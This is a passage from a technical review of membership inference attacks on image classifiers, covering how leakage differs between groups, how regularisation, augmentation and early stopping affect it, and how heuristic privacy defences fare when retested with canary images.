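which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Disparate vulnerability is a difference in V_z between two groups. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and Their Countermeasures*, take the difference in attack accuracy between groups that have the same class label. Their scale is half as wide, so attack accuracies of 60% and 55% differ by 5 points on it and by 10 points on the scale of Kulynych and colleagues.

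The main experiments on group differences used records or synthetic data instead of images. Kulynych and colleagues generated points from two groups, one with 2,500 training examples and the other, which was harder to classify, with between 100 and 2,500. Against small neural networks, the membership-inference attack was more successful on the second group at every size, and the difference grew as that group shrank. The difference was at most about two percentage points, but it appeared even though the models' test accuracy was close to 100%, so a developer who compared only accuracy between the groups could have missed it.

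Zhong and colleagues trained larger neural networks on census, criminal-justice and hospital records, and compared groups by gender and race. When two groups had the same label, the networks tended to leak more about the smaller one. The researchers traced this to the group's size and how far its data differed from the other group's, and found that the networks memorised more about smaller groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also reported more leakage from small or rare subgroups.

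Measurement is also least reliable for small groups. Kulynych and colleagues ran three attacks against a model that ignored its training data and so could not leak anything. One attack, used in earlier work, picks the loss threshold that best separates members from non-members in each group. With this attack, they still measured a difference between groups, and it was larger for smaller groups. With a few dozen examples, some threshold will separate members from non-members by chance. In a second test, the attack's estimate of vulnerability for a group of 50 examples was about 4% when the true value was zero. Kulynych and colleagues note that a preprint of their paper had used a method with the same bias. An attack trained on shadow models did not show this bias.

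### Whether differential privacy narrows the difference

DP caps the attacker's success on every example, and therefore in every group, but the groups can still differ widely. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the two limits on an attacker's errors allow an advantage of up to (e − 1)/(e + 1), or 46 percentage points, so one group could be that exposed and another not at all. Gomez and colleagues propose a tighter description of DP-SGD that lowers the maximum to about 11 points. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with DP narrows the difference in practice.

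Studies of records conflict on whether DP reduces the differences between groups. Zhong and colleagues found that it did, because the smaller groups gained more protection. Two ordinary ways of limiting overfitting had the same effect: an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Privacy for All* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found that DP changed the differences unpredictably and never removed them entirely. But Zhang and colleagues attacked decision trees that they had deliberately allowed to overfit, and compared groups by true positive rate alone. Zhong and colleagues' neural networks are closer to an image classifier, so their result is the better guide, though neither study shows what would happen with photographs of people.

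### Rare images and small groups

The evidence doesn't show that exposed pictures are pictures of minorities. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and its exposed pictures are unusual because something blocks the view, the subject is tiny or the label is wrong. A photograph of someone from the largest group in a dataset can be unusual in the same ways.

Group size is only a rough guide to how many similar pictures each member of the group has in the training set. A small group's images need not be rare. If a classifier detects smiles from the shape of the mouth, and mouths look alike in both groups, it learns most of what it needs for the smaller group from the larger group's pictures. Using synthetic data and logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, Kulynych and colleagues found no significant difference in vulnerability once the smaller group had 500 examples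 and the larger had 2,500. With neural networks, they found a difference between two groups of equal size, one of which was harder to classify.

The choice of attack can also affect which group appears more exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks identify different subsets of the training data, so two attacks with the same overall success could differ on which group leaks more. Attack accuracy is an average, so it can hide a few highly exposed people in one group. Comparing true positive rates at a low false positive rate would reveal them, but this requires many non-members from each group. With 200 non-members in a group, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives.

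## Regularisation, data augmentation and early stopping as defences

Several standard training techniques limit how closely a network fits individual pictures. Developers adopted them to raise test accuracy, but they can also weaken membership inference by making the network behave more similarly on members and non-members. They give no formal privacy guarantee. Unlike purpose-built heuristic defences, some of these techniques are already part of training for most image classifiers, so their measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. Adding random cropping to a network trained without augmentation changes much more than adding another technique to a network that already uses cropping.

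### How each technique affects confidence

Ordinary training keeps raising the network's confidence on members even after it classifies all of them correctly. Raising confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 and doubles the logit from 4.6 to 9.2. These late steps raise the logits of non-members less, so the gap between members and non-members widens. Regularisation, data augmentation and early stopping each interfere with this in a different way.

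- Weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the strength. Very high confidence usually requires large weights, which the penalty makes costly.
- Dropout, by switching off random units, keeps the network from relying on the few that respond to one peculiar picture.
- Early stopping ends training before the loss on members has fallen as far as it can, usually when accuracy on held-out pictures stops improving.
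- Data augmentation randomly alters each training picture every time it comes up, for example by cropping or mirroring it. Fitting the exact pixels of the original then helps less, and the extra variety raises confidence on non-members.
- Label smoothing changes the target. With n classes and strength s, training aims for a confidence of 1 − (n − 1)s/n in the true class and s/n in each of the others. For ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

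Lower confidence alone does not stop LiRA, because shadow models trained in the same way lose confidence too. The ship photographed from above has a mean logit of 4 when it is in the training set and 1 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a technique halved every logit, the means would be 2 and 0.5 and the standard deviations 0.5, so the likelihood ratio would still be about 90. A defence has to bring the two distributions closer together relative to their spread.

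### Cropping and stronger augmentation

Researchers first compared these techniques using attacks weaker than LiRA. In *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) tested eight of them on convolutional networks, against baselines trained without augmentation. Random cropping was among the most effective. At the setting that gave the highest accuracy, it cut the advantage of a loss-threshold attack by 49% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Much heavier cropping cut the advantage by 93% and 80%, but lowered accuracy by about 4% of its baseline value.

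*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) repeated the comparison with LiRA. Each ResNet-18 was trained on 30,000 CIFAR images, probably from CIFAR-10 given the accuracies. Cutout blanks out a random part of the image, and AutoAugment is a ready-made set of transformations for CIFAR.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
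|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 9.95% |
| Mirroring | 98.75% | 72.59% | 4.52% |
| AutoAugment | 99.4% | 80.75% | 2.91% |
| Cropping | 95.75% | 84.26% | 0.73% |
| Cropping and mirroring | 92.93% | 82.43% | 0.33% |
| All four | 94.94% | 89.15% | 0.18% |

The full combination raised test accuracy by 12.6 points and cut the attack's TPR more than 100-fold, almost to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Cropping alone accounts for a 27-fold reduction.

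Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found much more leakage from networks with similar augmentation. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, they also trained ResNet-18 networks on about 30,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with cropping and mirroring. LiRA found 8.20% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.33% in the table. But these networks reached 100% training accuracy and 92.8% test accuracy, about ten points above the corresponding network of Rahmani and colleagues. Augmentation makes a training set slower to fit, and the networks in the table had not finished fitting theirs. Part of their protection therefore probably comes from incomplete training, and a developer who trained them for longer to gain accuracy should expect more leakage.

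Kaya and colleagues found that early stopping and data augmentation interact strongly. Stopping halfway through training reduced accuracy by about 1% for an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, but by about 21% for one trained on heavily cropped images.

The best estimate of regularisation's effect on an accurate network comes from *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, which used 256 shadow models and queried each target with 18 versions of every picture. Its baseline ResNet-18 was already trained with cropping, mirroring and cutout, and reached 93.63% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The regularised version replaced cutout with rotation, colour changes and CutMix (which pastes part of one picture into another), added 10% dropout and doubled the weight decay. Test accuracy rose slightly, to 94.09%, and LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.27% to 2.72%. A variant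 of LiRA that assumes the same variance for every picture reached a TPR of 3.48% against the regularised network, so the TPR of the strongest attack on each network fell about threefold. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's TPR fell from 15.79% to 3.10%, and test accuracy fell by one point.

Regularisation also made it harder for an outside attacker to set a threshold using shadow models and apply it to the target. For the regularised CIFAR-10 network, thresholds meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, with wide variation between targets. On average, 91% of the attacker's membership predictions were correct when 10% of the candidates were members, and 67% were correct when 1% were members.

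Adding another technique does not always help. Li and colleagues added one technique at a time to networks that already used cropping and mirroring. The techniques included mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels; distillation, which trains a network on another network's outputs instead of the original labels; and DisturbLabel, which randomly replaces some labels with wrong ones during training.

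| Added technique | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 8.20% | 70.3% | 34.17% |
| Colour changes | 92.7% | 8.24% | 70.3% | 34.19% |
| Cutout | 93.1% | 7.71% | 70.3% | 34.71% |
| Mixup | 93.0% | 5.17% | 71.2% | 32.73% |
| Distillation | 93.2% | 7.04% | 72.6% | 28.70% |
| DisturbLabel | 92.7% | 5.88% | 69.9% | 19.53% |
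| Label smoothing | 92.9% | 5.22% | 72.2% | 39.21% |

Adding Cutout to Rahmani and colleagues' unaugmented network halved its leakage, but Cutout made almost no difference here. DisturbLabel reduced leakage the most on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Li and colleagues found that it lowered the memorisation scores of many atypical pictures, whereas colour changes left the scores about the same. Adversarial training, which trains on pictures altered to fool the network, greatly increased leakage. The standard version raised the TPR on CIFAR-10 to 23.78% and lowered test accuracy to 82.2%.

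### Attacks that use altered copies

A network trained on altered copies of a picture responds to them in a recognisable way, so an attacker can exploit augmentation by querying the network with such copies. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) derived the optimal attack on an augmented model and found that it uses the whole set of copies instead of a single picture. In one experiment in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), with only 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, such an attack grew stronger when the target models were trained with augmentation, even though those models generalised better. But *Membership-Doctor* (2022) compared models on six datasets and found that augmentation lowered leakage overall, even against attacks that used altered copies.

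Knowing which augmentation the developer used usually helps the attacker. Li and colleagues found that querying the target with ten altered copies of each image improved LiRA when the attacker knew the augmentation and weakened it otherwise. Rahmani and colleagues found that when the target was trained with AutoAugment alone, training the shadow models with it too made the attack up to five times as successful. When the target used all four techniques, however, training the shadow models the same way weakened the attack. An informed attacker can still choose simpler shadow models, and a better attack might use the information, so Rahmani and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge of complex training does not help an attacker is too broad.

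### Early stopping and weight decay

To measure early stopping, Rahmani and colleagues saved a network at six points during training and attacked each version.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 86% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 14.63% |
| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 18.28% |

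Stopping at the first checkpoint made the attack no better than guessing but lowered test accuracy by 9.4 points. Cropping was a much better trade-off, since it lowered the TPR to 0.73% and raised accuracy. Test accuracy was still rising at the last checkpoint, which leaked the most, so a developer who followed the usual rule of stopping when held-out accuracy no longer improves would have kept that checkpoint.

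Khalil and colleagues found almost no benefit from early stopping. They trained a DenseNet-12, a compact image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with attacks based on loss and entropy (how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the classes).

| Technique | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 87.91% | 0.603 |
| Early stopping | 99.97% | 87.93% | 0.602 |
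| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 99.99% | 91.46% | 0.571 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | 99.95% | 89.61% | 0.581 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.005 | 60.35% | 59.71% | 0.501 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005, and 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 0.560 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005, and 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 0.536 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 0.673 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4.95 | 59.51% | 59.55% | 0.500 |

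The two early-stopping results are compatible. Khalil and colleagues' stopping rule cut training time by 43%, but the network had already reached 99.97% training accuracy by then. Rahmani and colleagues' network also leaked a lot of membership information at near-perfect training accuracy, and early stopping protected it only when training ended while it still misclassified a sizeable share of its training images.

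The attacks and metrics differ too, so the effect sizes are not comparable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* ran a single-threshold attack and LiRA on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Regularisation lowered the single-threshold attack's AUC from 0.600 to 0.562, similar to the change Khalil and colleagues got from moderate weight decay. At an FPR of 0.1%, that attack did no better than guessing on either network, while regularisation cut LiRA's TPR from 10.27% to 2.72%. Khalil and colleagues' AUCs are therefore weak evidence about the most exposed pictures.

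Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and privacy in Khalil and colleagues' experiment, and 25% dropout improved both a little more. Doubling the weight decay undid part of the gain on both measures. With ten times the moderate weight decay, the attack did no better than guessing, but the network had hardly learned the task. The DP-SGD network had nearly the same accuracy and AUC as that network. Its accuracy of about 60% is well below what tuned private training achieves, so this result doesn't show how much differential privacy has to reduce accuracy.

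### Label smoothing

Label smoothing had raised doubts about regularisation as a defence several years earlier. On CIFAR-100, Kaya and colleagues found that it raised test accuracy by 5.9% relative to the baseline. It reduced the loss-threshold attack's advantage by 32%, but for an attack that uses all the output probabilities, it increased the advantage by 59%. They suggested that the network overfits the smoothed targets, so its outputs match the target pattern (such as 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others) more closely on members than on non-members. The loss-threshold attack misses this difference because it checks only for low loss.

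The effect of label smoothing on LiRA depends on the dataset. In Li and colleagues' table, it reduced the TPR from 8.20% to 5.22% on CIFAR-10 but increased it from 34.17% to 39.21% on CIFAR-100. Leakage also rose on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. An attack that thresholds the highest confidence became more accurate on all three datasets. Khalil and colleagues found that label smoothing increased AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.603 to 0.673. This does not contradict LiRA's lower TPR there, because the measurements concern different attacks and different parts of the ROC curve. Label smoothing is a poor privacy defence because it is hard to predict whether it will increase or reduce leakage.

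### Whether a simple gap predicts leakage

Running LiRA takes a lot of computation, so a simpler indicator would be useful. Rahmani and colleagues attacked more than 1,000 networks with the same architecture and similar training sets, and found that leakage rose clearly with the gap between training and test accuracy. Test accuracy was a worse predictor, since the attack's TPR varied up to 100-fold among networks with the same test accuracy and up to tenfold among networks with the same gap. Carlini and colleagues had reported large differences in leakage between models with similar gaps, and more leakage from more accurate models. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the models in that earlier work had trained on different pictures, some of them easier to attack.

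Li and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the accuracy gap and LiRA's TPR. Across their augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the confidence attack. But their networks all had gaps of about seven points, while the gaps in Rahmani and colleagues' networks varied much more. The gap helps identify severe overfitting but is a poor way to rank well-trained networks by membership-inference risk.

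*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* recommends the ratio of test loss to training loss, because accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the network is. On CIFAR-10, regularisation narrowed the accuracy gap only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, but it cut the loss ratio from 71 to 1.88. The ratio is less reliable for comparing networks trained on different datasets, however. The baseline CIFAR-100 network had a ratio of only about 10, yet LiRA identified more of its training members than of the CIFAR-10 baseline's.

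Kaya and colleagues proposed a measure that needs access to the network's weights. They altered each picture in tiny steps until the network's loss on it was as low as on a typical training picture, and recorded how large a change this took. If members need smaller changes than non-members, the network responds to them differently, and a future attack might exploit that. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with heavy cropping, the average change differed by only 4% between members and non-members. For networks trained with distillation it differed by 22%, although the loss-threshold attack had an advantage of 5% against them. They said the attack's low advantage gave a false sense of privacy. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the difference shrank under DP-SGD once ε was below about 2.

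### Classes that lose accuracy

None of these leakage experiments compared groups of people, although Hassanpour and colleagues measured accuracy, leakage and bias together for techniques of this kind. The evidence on classes is more extensive and shows that a technique can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on particular classes.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly strong random cropping, the strongest of which could keep as little as 8% of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. They attribute this partly to the fact that the same crop can preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. Weight decay and dropout, which do not alter the pictures,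 also helped some classes and harmed others. At 95% confidence, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of the classes for ResNet-50, and weight decay failed to improve 30.3%.

The effect can persist when developers reuse a network. Balestriero and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks' features fixed and trained only a new final layer to recognise species in the iNaturalist dataset. Adding random cropping to the original ImageNet training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

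Some of the apparent harm comes from ambiguous labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, re-scored ImageNet networks using annotations that allow several correct labels per picture. For the 50 classes that strong cropping had harmed most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, are separate ImageNet classes that mostly apply to the same pictures, and cropping only changes which of the two labels the network predicts. When any correct label counted, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping.

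Many of the real errors that remained came from interactions between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so a network trained to label that crop "car" starts to label pictures of wheels "car" too. Reducing augmentation for "wheel" does not fix this, because the misleading crops come from "car". Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off augmentation for the harmed classes. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, this lowered average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%. Adjusting augmentation instead for the classes whose false positives increased most raised it to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

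*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended the finding to methods that mix images together. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tested a further remedy, a training method, on five datasets and found that it reduced how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes.

### Groups and group-robust training

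Results for "barn spider" cannot show how a technique affects women and men within the same class. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) came closer to that question in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to classify hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures (0.9%) showed blond men. A second dataset, Waterbirds, pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land.

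They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. The strong weight decay was 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds.

| Dataset and training | Worst-group accuracy, usual settings | Worst-group accuracy, strong weight decay | Worst-group accuracy, early stopping |
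|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, strong regularisation kept average accuracy high but lowered the worst group's accuracy further. On CelebA, strong weight decay raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%. With group DRO, the same regularisation more than doubled the worst group's accuracy, while average accuracy fell by one to three points.

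Under the usual settings, both kinds of training fit almost every training picture, including those of the rarest group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has little to correct, and the failures appear only on new pictures. A strongly regularised network can't fit every picture, and if it is trained to minimise the average loss, it fits the rare group poorly. On CelebA, the worst group's training accuracy under this method fell from 99.9% to 40.4% with strong regularisation. Group DRO kept it at 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new pictures because regularisation had also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

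Strong weight decay can also improve the worst group's accuracy without group DRO. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that it did so in large networks when the loss gave small groups more weight, but not under ordinary training. Even with both reweighting and strong weight decay, making the network larger could still harm the worst group on CelebA.

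Average memorisation roughly equals the gap between training and test accuracy. For CelebA's worst group, that gap was 59 points under ordinary training with the usual settings, 3 points with strong weight decay, and 7 points with strong weight decay and group DRO. Combining the two should therefore make a network much more accurate on the rare group while reducing how much it memorises about that group, which suggests that leakage would fall too. Lower leakage remains a prediction, because Sagawa and colleagues ran no membership inference attacks and LiRA can identify some pictures with low memorisation. Rare groups might also stay more exposed than common ones. On Waterbirds, the gap with strong weight decay and group DRO was still 15.4 points in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest.

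## Heuristic defences retested on the most exposed images

Heuristic defences are meant to stop membership inference with less loss of accuracy than differential privacy, but they offer no guarantee. The papers that introduced them typically reported little leakage and better accuracy than DP-SGD. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr retested five of these defences on CIFAR-10. All five left some images highly exposed, and DP-SGD with very little noise protected such images better at similar accuracy.

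### The five defences

- HAMP trains the network to be less confident. When someone queries the finished network, it also replaces the confidences with random ones that keep the classes in the same order, so the prediction stays the same.
- RelaxLoss stops the average training loss from falling below a chosen value. Whenever the loss on a batch drops below it, the next step pushes the loss up again or evens out the confidences in the wrong classes.
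- SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data and then trains a final network to imitate them. For each picture, the final network learns only from networks that did not train on that picture.
- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains a first network on the private pictures and uses it to guide a generator of synthetic ones. A second network learns from the synthetic pictures, with the first network's outputs as labels, and never trains on the originals.
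- Self-supervised learning (SSL) first trains a network without labels to produce similar internal features for altered copies of the same picture. A simple classifier then learns the labels from those features. SSL is not primarily a privacy defence, but it departs from the kind of training that standard attacks assume. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

RelaxLoss appeared successful in its original evaluation. Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022) trained a small ResNet on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the defence raised test accuracy from 70.5% to 73.8% and lowered attack AUC from above 0.8 to 0.55. When the attacker could train shadow models with the same defence, the best attack was right 56% of the time, compared with 87.3% against the undefended network. A different defended network, trained on CIFAR-100, remained far more exposed, at 84.2%. All these figures are averages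 over images, and the loss attack used one threshold for every image.

### Why earlier tests missed the leakage

Aerni and colleagues blame three faults: averaging over a population, attacks that ignore how the defence works, and comparisons with weak DP-SGD networks.

Even the TPR at a low FPR is an average over all members. To show how misleading this can be, they describe a "defence" called name and shame. It announces whether one particular person's picture is in the training set and reveals nothing else. If the test covers |D| pictures, then

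TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

Suppose a defence fully exposes one person's picture out of 50,000 and protects the rest. The attacker's true-positive rate can then exceed the false-positive rate by only 0.002 percentage points. The defence would pass the usual test even though that person has no privacy, and adding more protected pictures would improve its score.

In real networks, exposure also varies between pictures. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. LiRA identified about 4% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. They also calculated the TPR and FPR for each picture separately, by comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. For the most exposed picture, the TPR was 99.9% at the same FPR. The most exposed pictures included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and an aeroplane without wings, the kind of rare or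 mislabelled pictures that networks tend to memorise.

An attack also has to suit the defence. HAMP scrambles the confidences that LiRA relies on, so Aerni and colleagues wrote an attack that uses only predicted labels. It queries the network with 18 altered copies of an image, records which ones the network classifies correctly, and uses shadow models to learn which patterns suggest membership. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 2.1% of the members, and the new attack found almost three times as many.

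The attack on SSL measured how similar the network's features were for altered copies of the same picture, since the first stage of training rewards that similarity. Against MoCo, this raised the TPR from 2.0% to 23.6%, but the attacker needs access to the internal features. With only the final outputs, the same method reached 3.6%.

The last fault is that earlier evaluations compared defences with weak DP-SGD baselines. None included a DP-SGD network with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most used the original 2016 algorithm without later improvements, and many required a moderate ε, such as 8 or less. Aerni and colleagues argue that a defence without a privacy guarantee should be compared with DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy, even if that leaves DP-SGD without a useful guarantee. The RelaxLoss evaluation had already allowed meaninglessly large values of ε, but it used the original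 algorithm, and its DP-SGD networks were much less accurate than the RelaxLoss ones.

### Inserting vulnerable examples

Training 20,000 networks for every defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues inserted canaries, examples designed to be about as exposed as the worst real ones.

1. They set aside 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and replaced them with canaries.
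2. For each defence they trained 64 networks. Every network trained on the other 49,500 pictures, and each canary went into half of the networks.
3. They attacked each network in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. They calculated the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% over the canaries alone.

This usually gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false positives.

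The default canary is a picture with a random wrong label. A network that trained on a frog labelled "ship" may give "ship" a high confidence for that picture, whereas a network that didn't will give it almost none. Random labels also keep the network from learning a pattern that the canaries share. If the canaries were 500 pictures of boats on land, the network would learn to recognise such pictures, and none of them would be unusual.

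Aerni and colleagues checked this choice on undefended networks, where mislabelled canaries came close to matching the most exposed real picture. The 500 most exposed real pictures were a worse substitute, with a TPR of 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Aerni and colleagues did not run this check on the defended networks, so the canary results for those networks show how exposed an unusual picture could be, but not that CIFAR-10 contains a picture that exposed under each defence.

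Two of the defences needed canaries other than mislabelled images. The first stage of SSL does not use labels, so a wrong label does not affect it. Aerni and colleagues instead used images from ImageNet, which look unlike those in CIFAR-10.

SELENA is vulnerable to near-duplicates in the training set. Suppose a mislabelled picture has a near-copy there. The final network is trained on the copy using the outputs of networks that did not train on the copy, but some of those networks trained on the mislabelled original and reproduce its wrong label. The TPR was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% for mislabelled canaries with duplicates. The second figure stays near 50% because the duplicate was in only half of the training sets. CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with different labels, such as a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane".

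### Leakage before and after

The table compares standard LiRA on randomly chosen images with the adapted attacks on canaries. Both leakage columns give the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Random pictures | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
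| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The stronger test, which uses canaries, changes the ranking of the defences as well as the amount of leakage measured. DFKD leaked the least of the heuristic defences on random pictures and almost the most on canaries. Its second network learns from the first network's outputs as well as from synthetic pictures, and those outputs can carry traces of the private pictures even when the synthetic ones do not look like the originals. Some earlier work had argued that this lack of resemblance made DFKD private.

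Of the retested defences, RelaxLoss fell furthest short of the privacy protection first claimed for it, probably because it controls only the average loss of a batch. A mislabelled image's loss can still drop from very high to moderate when the image is added to the training set, and LiRA detects that drop.

### DP-SGD with almost no guarantee

For the main comparison, Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to leak as little as possible while keeping at least 88% accuracy. They used large batches of 2,048 images, eight altered copies of each image and a running average of the weights. They set the noise low, at σ = 0.2, which is a tenth of the minimum that Gomez and colleagues suggest for their way of reporting guarantees.

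The resulting ε of about 3,558 is useless as a guarantee, because it allows one picture to change the probability of an outcome by a factor with more than 1,500 digits. Yet the attack found only 2.7% of the canaries. HAMP, the best heuristic defence on this measure, had the same accuracy but leaked about ten times as much.

This advantage disappears at higher accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD towards 92%, the TPR on canaries rose to 63.2%, worse than SELENA's 52.7% at about 93% accuracy. They consider neither network suitable for critical uses, and suspect that any network this accurate on CIFAR-10 must memorise some rare images, as Feldman's argument implies. The evidence therefore favours low-noise DP-SGD only at accuracies of about 88% to 91%, on one dataset and without pretraining on public images.

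### What a low average can hide about groups

Aerni and colleagues did not compare groups of people, and CIFAR-10 has no such groups. Their experiments show that a network with a low average TPR can still expose a few pictures almost fully. The idea that these pictures might come mostly from one group is an inference.

Suppose that 500 of the 25,000 faces in a training set belong to a small group, and that an attack correctly identifies 100 members, all from that group. The overall TPR is 0.4%, but it is 20% in the small group and zero for everyone else. If the developer adds another 25,000 faces from the larger group and nothing else changes, the overall TPR halves to 0.2%, while the small group's TPR stays at 20%.

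Exposure could concentrate in this way if one group had more rare or mislabelled pictures. Reporting the TPR for each group would reveal the problem in the example, but not a single highly exposed person in a large group. An audit would therefore need both group rates and a test of the most exposed pictures.

The canary method could be adapted to audit differences between groups, but random wrong labels would be a poor choice. They make any photograph unusual, whoever is in it, and so could mask those differences. Canaries would have to resemble the unusual pictures actually found in each group's data.

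Training many networks also eases the shortage of non-members in small groups. With 50 pictures from a group and 64 networks, an auditor can make 1,600 guesses about non-members, enough to allow one false positive at an FPR of 0.1%. The auditor would need 640 networks to match the 16 false positives of the original experiment.

### Whether attacks agree on who is exposed

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* ran seven attacks six times each against the same target network, with the same auxiliary data but different random seeds. It measured agreement between two runs as the number of members both found, divided by the number found by at least one. At an FPR of 10%, much looser than the usual 0.1%, average agreement was below 0.4 for every attack except the loss threshold, which involves no randomness. If two runs each find 1,000 members, an agreement of 0.4 means they share about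 570.

Most of the disagreement between runs came from how each run split the auxiliary data to train its shadow models. Different starting weights changed agreement by at most 0.05. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the runs of most attacks had fewer than ten identified members in common.

Different attacks also flagged different images as members, and combining the attacks found more members. On CIFAR-10, the best single run had a TPR of 1.0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Taking a majority vote over six runs of each of four attacks, then pooling the members each attack found, raised this TPR to 5.6%. A person missed by one run may therefore still be identified by another.

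That study ran LiRA with only 20 shadow models, but using more does not solve the problem. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* used 256, and the sets of images that LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates still changed greatly between runs. Ranking images by their likelihood ratios was more stable, although the top of the ranking was still unreliable in a single run. An auditor can therefore trust an estimate of how much a network leaks more than a list of exposed people from one run.

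Which attack looks strongest also depends on the conditions. The *Full-Pipeline Framework* benchmark by Chen and colleagues ran LiRA with only five shadow models and compared it with an attack that applies a separate threshold for each class to a confidence-based score.

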